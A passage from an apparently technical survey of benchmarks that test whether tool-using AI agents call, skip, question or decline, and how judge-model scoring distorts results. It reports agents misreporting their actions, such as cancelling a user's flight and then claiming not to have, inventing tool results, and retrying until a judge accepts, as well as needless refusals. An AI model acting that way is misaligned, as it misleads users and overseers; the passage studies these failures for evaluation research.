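| Agent-S2.5 | 49.5% | 35.3% | 71% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 43.3% | 36.3% | 84% |
| Qwen3-VL | 39.1% | 29.5% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.2% | 21.5% | 79% |
| OpenAI o3 | 25.2% | 21.0% | 83% |
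| Qwen2.5-VL | 14.8% | 10.9% | 74% |

Most of the shortfall in Claude 4 Sonnet's 36.3% comes from tasks it didn't complete, although Jia and colleagues describe the figure as a low rate of tool use. OpenAI o3 had a much lower TIR than Agent-S2.5, yet it made the expected choice on a larger share of the tasks it completed. Jia and colleagues also report that TIR rises with accuracy, which is largely a consequence of the formula. The ratio in the last column is only a partial solution because it leaves out the choices agents made on failed tasks. Reporting the choice on every task, separately from success, would avoid the problem.

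### Testing one call at a time

Running the model without tools shows whether it needs help with the request as a whole. For the flight to Rome, the result would be obvious and wouldn't show which calls in a long trace were necessary.

*AdaVDR* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests this by removing calls. Its agent answers questions about videos, using tools that find a segment, pick a frame, crop it and search the web for the cropped image. To test a call, the researchers withhold it and ask the same model for the information the call had supplied. For example, if the model can identify a person in blue directly from the video, they remove all four calls in the chain. Otherwise they test the calls within it. In the flight task, the test for step B would give the model the price in euros and ask for the price in kroner. A model with an outdated exchange rate would get it wrong, so the call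 would stay.

Removing one call at a time can mislead when calls overlap. If an agent runs the same flight search twice, it can do without either one but not both, so the test would mark both as unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues start with the longest chain, which guards against this when the duplicates are in the same chain.

They also used the test as a training signal, repeating it as the model changed and giving only half credit for a useful call that the model could have done without. This raised accuracy from 59% to 66% on one benchmark and from 52% to 55% on another. However, the agent took more turns overall after reinforcement learning. It made fewer calls to locate things in the video but more web searches.

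In *Making Every Tool Call Count*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) check before each call in training whether the model is seeking evidence that the question requires, and afterwards whether its next piece of reasoning contains that evidence. A correct final answer isn't enough to establish either, because two runs with the same answer may differ in how many of their calls were useful.

*PRIOR* (2026) instead has a judge model, GPT-6.1-Sol, decide whether an agent's first call was justified. The judge is given only the question and what happened before the call, so a lucky result can't influence the verdict. But the method examines only runs that contain a call, so it can estimate precision but not recall. *PRIOR* acknowledges that its judgments don't measure how often a model answered directly when a tool would have helped.

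### Calling a tool and ignoring the result

The four outcomes also count a needed call as a success even if the model then ignores what the tool returned. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests for this. In 750 tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, a simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one a model would probably remember, so an answer with the remembered value suggests that the model ignored the tool. Another 250 control tasks provide the same tools but don't require any. A rule-based program and two judge models label each run by majority vote.

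| Model | Used the result correctly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Called a tool on control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 98.4% |

(In the small remainder of the 750 tasks, the model added invented details to the result.)

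Most of the 19 models skipped the tool far more often than they ignored its result. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception. It called a tool on nearly every control task, and on the tasks that required one, it ignored about 38% of the results it obtained. A test that recorded only whether the model made a call would have missed these ignored results.

The rate at which models ignore results also varies by subject. In the conference poster, Soni reports a median rate of 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity, using the rule-based program's stricter count and excluding the two Llama models. The finance tasks require figures such as share prices, and a model may already have a plausible number in memory.

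Ignoring a result isn't always a mistake, though. Tools can be faulty, and the simulated values are wrong by design wherever the model's memory is right. A remembered share price is almost certainly out of date, so the model should use the tool's value. If a point of law hasn't changed, doubting the tool may be reasonable, and the best response might be to report the conflict. Under the benchmark, the model would still have to use the tool's value.

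### How far measured need depends on the test

Model-relative need depends on how many times the researchers ask the model each question. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, and one failure in N attempts is enough to count the tool as needed, the chance of that label is 1 − p^N. For a question that the model gets right 95% of the time, this is 5% with one attempt, 40% with ten and 54% with fifteen. When Cheng and colleagues went from five attempts to fifteen, the average share of questions needing a tool rose from 22.5% to 31.4% on TruthfulQA and from 26.2% to 34.7% on arithmetic. Raising the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's output, had a smaller effect. The choice of N sets how reliable an unaided answer must be, so shares of needed calls aren't comparable between studies that used different numbers of attempts.

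A correct guess can also be mistaken for knowledge. Repeating the question helps if the model's guesses vary. A model picking at random among four options has a 25% chance of being right once, but only about one chance in a million of being right ten times in a row. Repetition doesn't help if the model always makes the same guess. Suppose the question is whether it will rain in Rome on 3 May, and the stored answer is no. A model that always predicts dry weather in Rome will be right ten times out of ten, and the test will score it as not needing the weather tool, even though it has no forecast for that day.

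The prompt and settings affect both how much a model appears to need a tool and how often it calls one. Wu and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens (roughly 400 words), and some models might need less help if they had more room to reason. A model may also call a tool much less often when told that calls are expensive, as Qwen3-4B did, even though its ability to answer without the tool hasn't changed.

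Finally, need does not account for the downside of making a call. Take the model from the first example, and suppose that each wrong answer adds 1 to its loss, each call adds c, and the tool always supplies the right answer. The model missed 8 needs and made 60 calls, so its loss is 8 + 60c. Always calling would give a loss of 100c, and never calling would give 20. If c is 0.05, the three losses are 11, 5 and 20, so always calling is best. If c is 0.5, they are 38, 50 and 20, so never calling is best. At c = 0.2, all three are 20. For any c, always calling or never calling does at least as well as the model's decisions, because its calls are unrelated to its needs. A model that called on 16 of the 20 questions where it needed help and on only 8 of the other 80 would have a loss of 4 + 24c, which is 8.8 at c = 0.2.

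## Recognising that the tools cannot do the task

A model may correctly judge that it needs a tool even though the developer hasn't supplied a suitable one. In the flight task, this happens if the agent has no way to send email. A yes-or-no awareness score doesn't capture this problem, because the request still needs a tool.

### Four cases, four responses

Small changes to the flight request separate four cases:

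| Case | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| No tool needed | "What is the capital of Italy?" | Answer directly |
| Tool needed and present | The full request, with all four tools | Call the tools |
| Tool needed but missing | The full request, with no email tool | Say that it can't send the email |
| Request incomplete, or unwise to act on | The full request, with no date | Ask for the date |

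MetaTool's awareness question does not distinguish between three of these cases, because the correct answer is yes whether the tool is present, missing, or unusable until the user gives a date. A test that records only whether the model calls a tool does not distinguish between a different set of three, because the model should make no call when it needs no tool, when the right tool is missing, or when the date is missing.

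Some requests are complete but still unwise to act on. If a user asks the agent to cancel a flight and rebook on the next one, but the next one is full, the agent should report this before cancelling anything.

The missing email tool blocks only step D. The agent could still find the flight, convert the price, check the weather and write the summary in the chat. Benchmarks often don't allow for partial help like this and require the agent to decline the whole task.

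### Choosing none of the tools

Huang and colleagues included a missing-tool test in MetaTool. They gave each model a request and a list of tools from which they had removed the right tool and the ones most similar to it. The correct choice was none of them. ChatGPT chose nothing in 50.35% of cases, and in 78.49% when the prompt included five examples. Every other model stayed below 16%, even with examples, and the models sometimes invented tools that weren't on the list.

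A model that never chose a tool would score 100% on this test, so the result means little without a test in which the right tool is present. MetaTool includes one, in which the model chooses from a list of similar tools. ChatGPT scored 73% on it when given five examples, so it wasn't always refusing to choose. Vicuna-7b had the best score without examples, also 73%, but when the right tool was missing, it chose no tool in only 1.5% of cases.

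The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe in a paper of the same name, has similar tests, called irrelevance tests. None of the functions supplied fits the request, and the model passes if it makes no call. EvalScope's *BFCL v4*, a guide to running the benchmark, lists 240 such items and another 884 in the "live" part of the test. Irrelevance makes up 10% of the overall score, according to LLM Reference's *BFCL*. The highest overall score on that site in October 2026 was 77.5, which a model could reach with any irrelevance score from 0 to 100.

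*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) points out two weaknesses in the test. The functions often have so little to do with the request that a model can easily reject them. The test also doesn't check what the model does instead of calling a function, so a model that makes up a forecast for tomorrow's weather still passes.

### A question that earns nothing

BFCL also contains longer conversations in which a function or a required value is missing on one turn. Under the benchmark's own definition, the model should ask for the missing item. However, Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found that the scorer skips this turn and bases the result on the others. A scripted user supplies the missing item on the next turn, whatever the model did.

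Liu and Han scored the skipped turn by comparing it with the same turn in the original conversation, where nothing was missing. They recorded whether the model attempted a call that would change something, such as placing an order. Looking something up didn't count. Their decision accuracy is the balanced accuracy of this choice, the average of the first two columns below. These are the results for five of the seven models on 223 pairs:

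| Model | Acts when nothing is missing | Holds back when something is | Decision accuracy | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% | 32.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.7% | 66.8% | 78.3% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 58.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% | 22.9% |

The top four are too close to rank with confidence, but the official score clearly doesn't measure this decision. GPT-5.4 came first of the seven on decision accuracy and sixth on the official score. When Liu and Han added an instruction telling it to act without asking questions, its official scores on the two kinds of incomplete conversation rose by 13.5 and 16 points. Its decision accuracy barely changed, because it acted more often both when it should and when it shouldn't. A developer who tuned an agent to the official score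 could therefore teach it to act when it shouldn't.

### Calling, asking, declining or making it up

When2Call tests what the model does instead of calling a tool. It has four response options: answer directly, call a tool, ask a follow-up question, or say that it can't answer. The benchmark includes only questions that depend on a tool, so a direct answer is always wrong.

Ross and colleagues started from BFCL's live questions and kept 1,295 for which a tool call is correct. They then used a language model to produce altered versions of them. In 1,062 of these, it left out a value that the tool requires, so the model being tested should ask for it. In another 1,295, it changed the request to something related to the tool but beyond what the tool can do. For example, a user might ask for a student's grades when the tool returns only general student records. These mismatches are harder to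 spot than those in BFCL.

In a smaller version with 300 questions and a judge model, GPT-4-Turbo chose the right kind of response 64% of the time and GPT-4o 61%. On BFCL's irrelevance test, GPT-4-Turbo scored 36% and GPT-4o 84%. How well a model avoids unrelated tools is evidently a poor predictor of how well it chooses the right response when the mismatch is subtle.

More recently, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 families. Their paper shares the main title *To Call or Not to Call* with the study by Wu and colleagues. The models scored between 55% and 70% overall, and all six did well when a call was correct and much worse when it was not. The researchers estimated each model's built-in bias towards calling and adjusted the model's internal state to cancel that bias. This raised accuracy by 4 to 17 points in five of the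 models on questions where the right response was not to call a tool, and raised overall accuracy by up to 5 points.

Models can also call tools too rarely. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) report nearly equal balanced accuracies on When2Call for two older open models, 0.65 for Gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. But Gemma rarely called a tool even when it should have, while Phi called one on most questions.

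Dong and colleagues separate such cases using two measures from signal-detection theory, which describes how an observer decides whether a signal is present. H is the share of questions on which the model calls a tool when it should, and F is the share on which it calls one when it shouldn't. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

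Criterion: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Suppose one model has H = 90% and F = 50%, and another has H = 50% and F = 10%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 70% and a sensitivity of about 1.28, so they tell the two kinds of question apart equally well. Their criteria are −0.64 and +0.64, so the first calls tools too often and the second too rarely. A different prompt may correct a bad criterion, but a model with low sensitivity still has trouble telling when to call a tool.

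Noticing that something is missing and completing the task are also separate abilities. In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they had enough information, or the right tools, and recorded whether they completed the task. Their benchmark, FAIL-TaLMs, has 1,749 examples: 575 with a complete request and the necessary tools, 599 with a necessary detail removed from the request, and 575 with a necessary tool removed. A model shows awareness if it answers "no" or "I don't know", and a panel of GPT-4o graders decides whether it completed the task.

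| What is missing | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, aware | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed | GPT-4o, aware | GPT-4o, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detail in the request | 42% | 31% | 18% | 36% |
| A tool | 70% | 25% | 6% | 28% |

When nothing was missing, Claude correctly classified 94% of cases and GPT-4o 100%. Balanced accuracy for missing tools was therefore 82% for Claude and 53% for GPT-4o, whose output was almost always that it had the right tools, whether or not it did. Yet GPT-4o completed slightly more of the tasks with something missing.

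GPT-4o said that nothing was missing and then completed the task on 33% of the requests with a detail removed. Some of these successes were reasonable guesses. If a user asks how "the stock" is doing today without naming a company, a model may report the S&P 500 index, which could well be what the user meant. So a missing detail doesn't always mean that the model should ask. Still, asking often helped. Both models completed 61% of these requests when the researchers let them put questions to a person. When a tool was missing, being able to ask a person made no difference to their overall results.

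### Removing the tools that every success used

Building infeasible tasks by hand is slow because someone has to decide which tools each task requires. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, automated this step. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt tasks from four existing benchmarks, then removed the tools that appeared in the traces of every successful run.

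Suppose three agents complete the flight task with these tools:

- Agent 1: flight search, currency converter, weather, email
- Agent 2: flight search, currency converter, weather, email, calendar
- Agent 3: flight search, web search (for the exchange rate), weather, email

All three used flight search, weather and email, so the method removes those. It keeps the currency converter, because Agent 3 managed without it.

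The researchers produced 1,036 infeasible tasks this way from 2,327 originals. They told nine models to check whether the tools were sufficient and, if not, to reply only with STOP and what was missing. The false continue rate is the share of infeasible tasks on which a model didn't stop. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks for five of the models.

| Model | Original tasks completed | False continue rate |
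|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |

The two models that stopped most reliably also completed the fewest original tasks. They may have been stopping on some feasible tasks too, but the completion rate can't show this because needless stops and failed attempts both count as incomplete.

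The same uncertainty affects the study's most striking result. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of infeasible tasks when it worked alone. When it planned the task and GPT-OSS-120B carried out the plan, the rate was 2.6%. Cheng, Cai and colleagues suggest that planning exposes missing tools early, which is plausible. But they tested these pairs only on infeasible tasks, so a planner that stopped at the slightest doubt would have scored just as well.

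They also list hundreds of infeasible tasks that models supposedly completed correctly, and suggest that the models had memorised the answers. However, these counts match the numbers of runs that didn't stop, so they don't show that any of the answers were right. For instance, GPT-5.5's 106 "correct" completions on BFCL tasks are 23.8% of the 445 infeasible tasks, which is the same as its false continue rate there.

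### Workarounds that nobody tried

A tool that appears in every recorded success may still be unnecessary. Suppose a workaround exists and 20% of successful runs use it. The chance that none of three independent successes uses it is 0.8³, or 51%, and the method would then wrongly treat the usual tool as essential. Getting that chance below 5% would take 14 successes. It may take even more in practice, because agents have little reason to look for a workaround while the usual tool is available.

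Two annotators checked 283 of the tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible. In eight of the 15 exceptions, another tool could do the same job. One task, for example, no longer had a dictionary but still had an encyclopedia and a search engine. In two others, the request already contained the information the missing tool would have looked up. The remaining five were unclear.

If the same error rate holds for all 1,036 tasks, about 55 have the wrong label. That is too few to explain the results. Even if GPT-5.5 continued on all 55, they would account for only about 5 of its 23.5 points. But the annotators worked from the task and the list of remaining tools, so they could also have overlooked workarounds.

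A stronger check is to remove the tool and see whether any agent reaches the goal anyway. Liu and Han did something close to this with BFCL. For example, when the function for moving a file is missing, an agent can copy the file, check the copy and delete the original. They replayed the models' actions after a function was removed, using only runs that had followed the expected path until then. Depending on the model, 14% to 24% of these attempts reached the same final state as the reference solution. Counting those attempts as correct raised each model's decision accuracy by one to three points.

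Depending on the rules, an agent can be wrong to use a workaround even when it would reach the goal. Without an email tool, for example, an agent might send the flight summary as a calendar invitation, which some users would welcome and others would find odd. Under BFCL's definition, the agent should ask first, and Cheng, Cai and colleagues' prompt forbids workarounds that use unrelated tools.

### Scoring refusals together with completed tasks

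An agent that declines every task has a perfect false continue rate of zero. Adding feasible tasks helps, but the result then depends on the proportion of feasible tasks. Cheng, Cai and colleagues also report a combined score, the share of all tasks that the agent either completed when feasible or stopped when infeasible. Their τ-bench tasks include 165 feasible and 107 infeasible ones, so an agent that always stopped would score 107 / 272 = 39%, higher than the 37% scored by the best single model, GPT-5.5.

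Pairing tasks prevents an agent from scoring well by always acting or always declining. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs, each with one version that the agent should carry out and one that it should decline or query. The versions differ in a single detail, such as a missing tool, a missing value or a conflict between two records. A program follows each feasible version's dependency graph to confirm that the task can run. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs on which the agent handles both versions correctly. An agent that ignores the difference and acts with probability p gets p × (1 − p) of the pairs right on average, which is at most 25%.

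The next table compares the scores of two agents that never tell feasible and infeasible tasks apart.

| Score | Always declines | Always tries, and completes every feasible task |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible tasks declined | 100% | 0% |
| Combined score on the τ-bench tasks | 39% | 61% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Paired accuracy | 0% | 0% |

AgentAbstain tested 17 models. These are the paired accuracies of five of them:

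| Model | All eight kinds of obstacle | Missing tool | Missing value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 96.7% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 80.0% | 55.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 86.1% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 75.4% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 55.6% | 51.6% |

Missing tools were the easiest obstacle, with an average of 67% over all 17 models, and conflicting evidence was the hardest, at 28%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two Claude models in the table declined every missing-tool task whose feasible version they had handled correctly. The missing-tool pairs that they lost were therefore all ones where they had failed the feasible version. (Each kind of obstacle has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted each task once, so small differences may be due to chance.)

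Models with almost the same paired accuracy can still have opposite weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and declined 65.4% of those it should have declined. Claude Opus 4.7's figures were 76.5% and 79.0%. Acting correctly here means taking the required actions, not necessarily completing the whole task well, so the 90.5% and 76.5% aren't completion rates.

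For tasks that change something, Liu and colleagues check the agent's tool calls as well as its final message. In 2.6% of runs on tasks that the agent should have declined, it took the critical action and then claimed that it had not. On one task, seven models cancelled the user's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the user without a flight. A judge model that read only the final message could have counted this as a proper refusal.

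## Pass rate decided by a judge model

ToolBench has the best-known pass rate decided by a judge model. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) describe the benchmark in *ToolLLM*. They collected 16,464 functions from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for web services, and had ChatGPT write requests that would use them. To score agents, they built ToolEval, which gives ChatGPT the agent's run and a set of rules for judging it. They didn't store correct answers because the services' results change over time and a request can have any number of acceptable solutions.

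Some of the requests are impossible. ChatGPT wrote the requests under instructions to make up any details a tool would need, such as an address or a company name, so a request may depend on a web page or email account that doesn't exist. ToolEval therefore has to judge whether the task can be done, as well as judging the agent's answer.

### From two verdicts to a pass

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, describe how ToolEval reaches its result. The judge first decides whether the task is solvable, and then whether the agent's answer solves it. It can answer "unsure" to either question. The two verdicts combine as follows:

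| | Answer solved | Answer unsure | Answer unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task solvable | Pass | Random | Fail |
| Task unsure | Pass | Random | Random |
| Task unsolvable | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The bottom row means that an agent passes an unsolvable task whatever it does. Under Qin and colleagues' stricter written rules, an agent passes such a task if it declines, gives up or unexpectedly finds a real solution, but fails if it makes up an answer. However, *AnyTool* (Du, Wei and Zhang, 2024) also reports that ToolBench counts every unsolvable task as solved, so the scoring apparently didn't enforce the rule against made-up answers.

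The written rules also count giving up on a solvable task as a pass if the agent has tried all the tools and none returned anything useful. This seems fair to the agent, but it makes the pass rate harder to interpret as the share of tasks completed.

Whether a run passes can depend on how "solvable" is defined. Under Qin and colleagues' rules, a request can count as solvable if just one tool might help. The flight request without an email tool would be solvable, so an agent that found the flight, converted the price, checked the weather and reported that it couldn't send the email would fail. A judge that required tools for the whole task would label the request unsolvable and pass the same run.

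ToolBench's definition of a pass has also changed. In the main text of *ToolLLM*, an agent passes if it gives a final answer within 200 actions, and rules exclude apologies presented as answers. The solvability verdict appears only in an appendix, which probably describes a later version of ToolEval. The project announced a new version on 29 September 2023, according to a copy of its notice on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. On one group of tasks, the main text reports a pass rate of 78.0% for ChatGPT with tree search, which lets the agent back up and try another branch. Guo and colleagues quote 54.5% as ToolBench's reported score for the same group and method. The new definition probably explains much of the difference.

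### Credit for tasks that nobody solved

Leaving aside the unsure verdicts, let U be the number of tasks judged unsolvable, S the number solved and F the number that were solvable but not solved. ToolBench's pass rate is

(U + S) / (U + S + F)

Suppose the judge considers 300 of 1,000 tasks unsolvable and finds that the agent solved 350 of the rest. The pass rate is (300 + 350) / 1,000 = 65%. An agent that solved nothing would still score 300 / 1,000 = 30%.

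According to Du and colleagues, the judge decides whether a task is solvable by looking at the tools that the agent's own search program selected. When they replaced these with randomly chosen tools, GPT-4 called almost every task unsolvable and the pass rate rose to 99.0%. An agent with a bad search program could therefore score higher than an agent with a good one.

Their correction leaves the unsolvable tasks out:

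S / (S + F)

In the example, this gives 350 / 700 = 50%, and the agent that solved nothing scores zero. The correction works only if someone removes the unsolvable tasks beforehand, using the same list for every agent. If the 300 tasks were solvable and the agent failed them all, its score should be 350 / 1,000 = 35%.

The original formula also distorts comparisons between agents. If u is the share of tasks judged unsolvable and s is the share of the remaining tasks that the agent solves, the pass rate is u + (1 − u) × s. An agent that solves 50% of the remaining tasks gets 65% when u is 0.3, while one that solves 60% gets 64% when u is 0.1. The first agent is worse but scores higher because the judge labeled more of its tasks unsolvable.

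Du and colleagues reviewed ToolBench's 1,100 test tasks by hand and kept 632. They removed requests that were vague, had missing or fake details, or named a particular service. GPT-4's results suggest that some of the removed tasks were possible, or that the judge accepted answers to impossible ones. In one group of 200 tasks, GPT-4 with ToolBench's search program scored 33.0% on the full group and 24.5% on the 98 tasks that remained. If both figures come from the same runs, the judge marked about 42 of the 102 removed tasks as solved.

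### The same tasks, with different verdicts

In February 2024, Guo and colleagues tested whether ToolEval gave consistent results. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo attempt the same 200 tasks three times with each of two methods, one that followed a single path and one that used tree search. A version of GPT-3.5 also judged the attempts.

| Method and run | Tasks judged unsolvable | Tasks unsure | Answers judged solved | Answers unsure | Pass rate |
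|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single path, 1 | 23 | 9 | 19 | 11 | 33.0% |
| Single path, 2 | 29 | 6 | 16 | 10 | 31.5% |
| Single path, 3 | 40 | 9 | 20 | 13 | 37.5% |
| Tree search, 1 | 68 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 50.5% |
| Tree search, 2 | 59 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 46.5% |
| Tree search, 3 | 54 | 14 | 22 | 21 | 55.0% |

On average, tree search had a pass rate almost 17 points higher than the single-path method. But it solved only one or two more tasks per run, which accounts for less than one point. The judge called an average of 60 tasks unsolvable after tree search and 31 after the single-path method, which accounts for about 15 points. These counts should have been the same because the tasks were identical. Most of the remaining gap probably came from the random outcomes for unsure verdicts, which were also more common after tree search.

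(The counts don't quite add up. In the first single-path run, even if every unsure case had become a pass, there would have been at most 62 passes, or 31.0%. ToolEval takes a majority vote over several judgments, so the counts and the pass rate may come from slightly different verdicts.)

In the re-test, neither method solved many tasks, perhaps because many of the tools had stopped working, so the result doesn't show that tree search was useless. When Guo and colleagues later gave GPT-3.5 Turbo working or simulated tools and used a stronger judge, it scored 63.0% with tree search and 46.6% without. The original pass rate favoured tree search mostly for the wrong reason, but tree search may still be the better method.

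### Comparing two runs

ToolBench's other score is win rate, the share of tasks on which a judge prefers an agent's run to that of a reference agent. Qin and colleagues used ChatGPT with the single-path method as the reference. A run that passes beats one that fails. If both pass or both fail, the judge compares how complete and accurate the answers are, how well they explain any failure, how many milestones the agents reached, how many potentially useful tools they tried, and how many calls they repeated. A tie counts as half a win. GPT-4 with tree search won 64.2% of comparisons and tied 12.4%, so its win rate was 70.4%.

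Win rate can distinguish between two agents that both complete a task, but it doesn't measure how many tasks either one completes. An agent could win most comparisons because it explained its failures slightly better. The judge's criteria also favour trying more tools, so an agent that makes needless calls may win more often.

Win rate was no more stable than pass rate in the re-test. Against the first single-path run, the other two single-path runs had win rates of 46.5% and 53.0%, and the three tree-search runs had 54.0%, 48.0% and 56.0%. Guo and colleagues also compared the preferences of two judge models with human labels on 50 pairs of runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the labels on 56% of the pairs and GPT-4 Turbo on 78%. Qin and colleagues report that even experts often disagreed about which run was better, since some preferred a quick answer and others preferred an agent that cross-checked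 its information with more tools.

### Fixed tasks and simulated tools

StableToolBench, by Guo and colleagues, tries to repair ToolBench by deciding once which tasks are solvable, rather than asking the judge on every run. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 assessed all 1,100 tasks, and StableToolBench keeps the 765 that the models considered solvable. An agent's solvable pass rate depends only on whether the judge thinks it solved these tasks.

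The fixed list treats every agent alike, but it may be wrong about some tasks. On a sample of 100 tasks, the three models' verdicts on solvability matched human labels 80%, 82% and 71% of the time. A majority vote would be right about 87% of the time if their errors were independent, but the models probably share some errors, so the true figure may be lower. Du and colleagues' list is also at least 133 tasks shorter than this one, although they removed other tasks as well as impossible ones.

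Guo and colleagues also replaced the live services, many of which no longer worked. They had GPT-4 Turbo write a test call for each of the 16,464 functions, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. The services had decayed less than this suggests, because about a quarter of all the calls failed from errors in how the benchmark handled the documentation, which the researchers later fixed. Excluding those calls, about 60% succeeded.

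In StableToolBench, a tool call goes through up to three stages:

1. The program looks for a stored result from an earlier call with the same arguments.
2. If there is none, it calls the real service.
3. If the service fails, GPT-4 Turbo makes up a plausible result from the documentation and up to five real examples.

The program stores the new result, real or simulated, so that later agents get the same one. When Guo and colleagues reran four agents whose earlier calls were already in the store, about 97% of the results came from it. For four newer agents, the share was 76% to 91%. When the researchers disabled half of the working tools, no agent's average score changed by more than two points.

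Results can be stable without being true. In a weather task, Guo and colleagues want the simulator to return a reasonable temperature, not the real one. Three annotators compared real and simulated results from 70 functions and couldn't reliably tell which were real. For the flight to Rome, the simulator could make up a believable fare. This would test whether the agent uses the fare correctly, but not whether it finds the cheapest flight.

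Tasks that change data pose a bigger problem, because the simulator's prompt includes the current call but not the agent's earlier ones. If an agent makes a reservation and then looks it up, nothing in the prompt ensures that the simulated result will match the reservation.

### Training a model to imitate tools

*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaced GPT-4 Turbo with MirrorAPI, a smaller model trained to imitate the services. MirrorAPI has 7 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on 95,272 pairs of requests and results from 7,437 functions. Most simulators are too helpful, so the training data included about 10,000 calls that had failed because of missing or incorrect arguments.

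Simulated results were compared with real ones using BLEU, which scores overlapping sequences of words from 0 to 100. On functions missing from its training data, MirrorAPI scored 35.6 for successful calls and GPT-4o scored 13.4. For failed calls, the scores were 89.9 and 10.7. MirrorAPI was evidently much better at reproducing error messages, which are needed to test whether an agent can recover from errors.

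To find out whether simulation changes pass rates, the researchers wrote new tasks and kept 158 for which the real tools worked. They ran three models, each with and without tree search. Pass rates with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real tools, while pass rates with tools simulated by GPT-4o were considerably lower. This is good evidence that MirrorAPI can stand in for working services. It is weaker evidence about broken services, because the researchers had filtered those out and acknowledge that MirrorAPI doesn't cover connection failures.

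### How often judges agree with people

The four papers each compared judge models with human labels, but they asked different questions about different samples.

| Benchmark | Judge | Question | Sample | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolEval | ChatGPT | Pass or fail? | 300 tasks for each of three agents | 87.1% |
| AnyTool | GPT-3.5 | Solved? | AnyTool's answers to one group of tasks | 73.9% |
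| AnyTool | GPT-4 | Solved? | The same answers | 96.5% |
| StableToolBench | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Solvable? | 100 tasks | 65% |
| StableToolBench | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Solved? | 50 answers | 68% |
| StableToolBench | GPT-4 Turbo | Solvable? | 100 tasks | 80% |
| StableToolBench | GPT-4 Turbo | Solved? | 50 answers | 74% |
| MirrorAPI | GPT-4o | Is the final answer complete? | 77 answers | 88% |
| MirrorAPI | GPT-4 Turbo | Is the final answer complete? | 77 answers | 97% and 91% (two annotators) |

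ToolEval's 87.1% and StableToolBench's 65% and 68% measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. ToolEval's figure is agreement on the final pass or fail after a majority vote, while StableToolBench's figures are accuracies on the two separate verdicts. Agreement also depends on the mix of cases, as accuracy does on an awareness test, so a judge that always answered "unsolved" would score high agreement on a sample of mostly failed runs.

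The StableToolBench samples are small, too. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged 34 of 50 answers correctly, and GPT-4 Turbo judged 37 correctly. The margin of error is around ±13 percentage points, so this test is weak evidence that GPT-4 Turbo was the better judge of whether an agent had solved a task. There is stronger evidence that it was better at judging whether tasks could be solved and at comparing runs.

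Judge errors tend to shrink the differences between agents. Suppose an agent truly solves a share p of its tasks, and the judge is right 68% of the time about both solved and unsolved ones. The measured pass rate is

0.68 × p + 0.32 × (1 − p) = 0.32 + 0.36 × p

An agent that solves nothing scores 32%. Agents that solve 20% and 60% of tasks score about 39% and 54%, so a 40-point gap shrinks to about 14. With a judge that is right 90% of the time, they score 26% and 58%. Real errors are unlikely to be spread this evenly. If one agent's writing style makes the judge more likely to pass its answers, the judge can also rank the agents wrongly.

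An agent can benefit from these errors by trying again until the judge accepts its answer. In AnyTool, an agent built by Du and colleagues, GPT-4 reviews each solution, and if it judges the task unsolved, the agent looks for more tools and tries again. GPT-4 also decides the final score. If a judge wrongly accepted 5% of bad answers, independently each time, an agent with five attempts at an impossible task would get one accepted 23% of the time. Removing the retries cut AnyTool's pass rate on one group of tasks from 58.9% to 19.6%. Much of that difference may come from tasks the retries actually solved, since each retry also brings in new tools.

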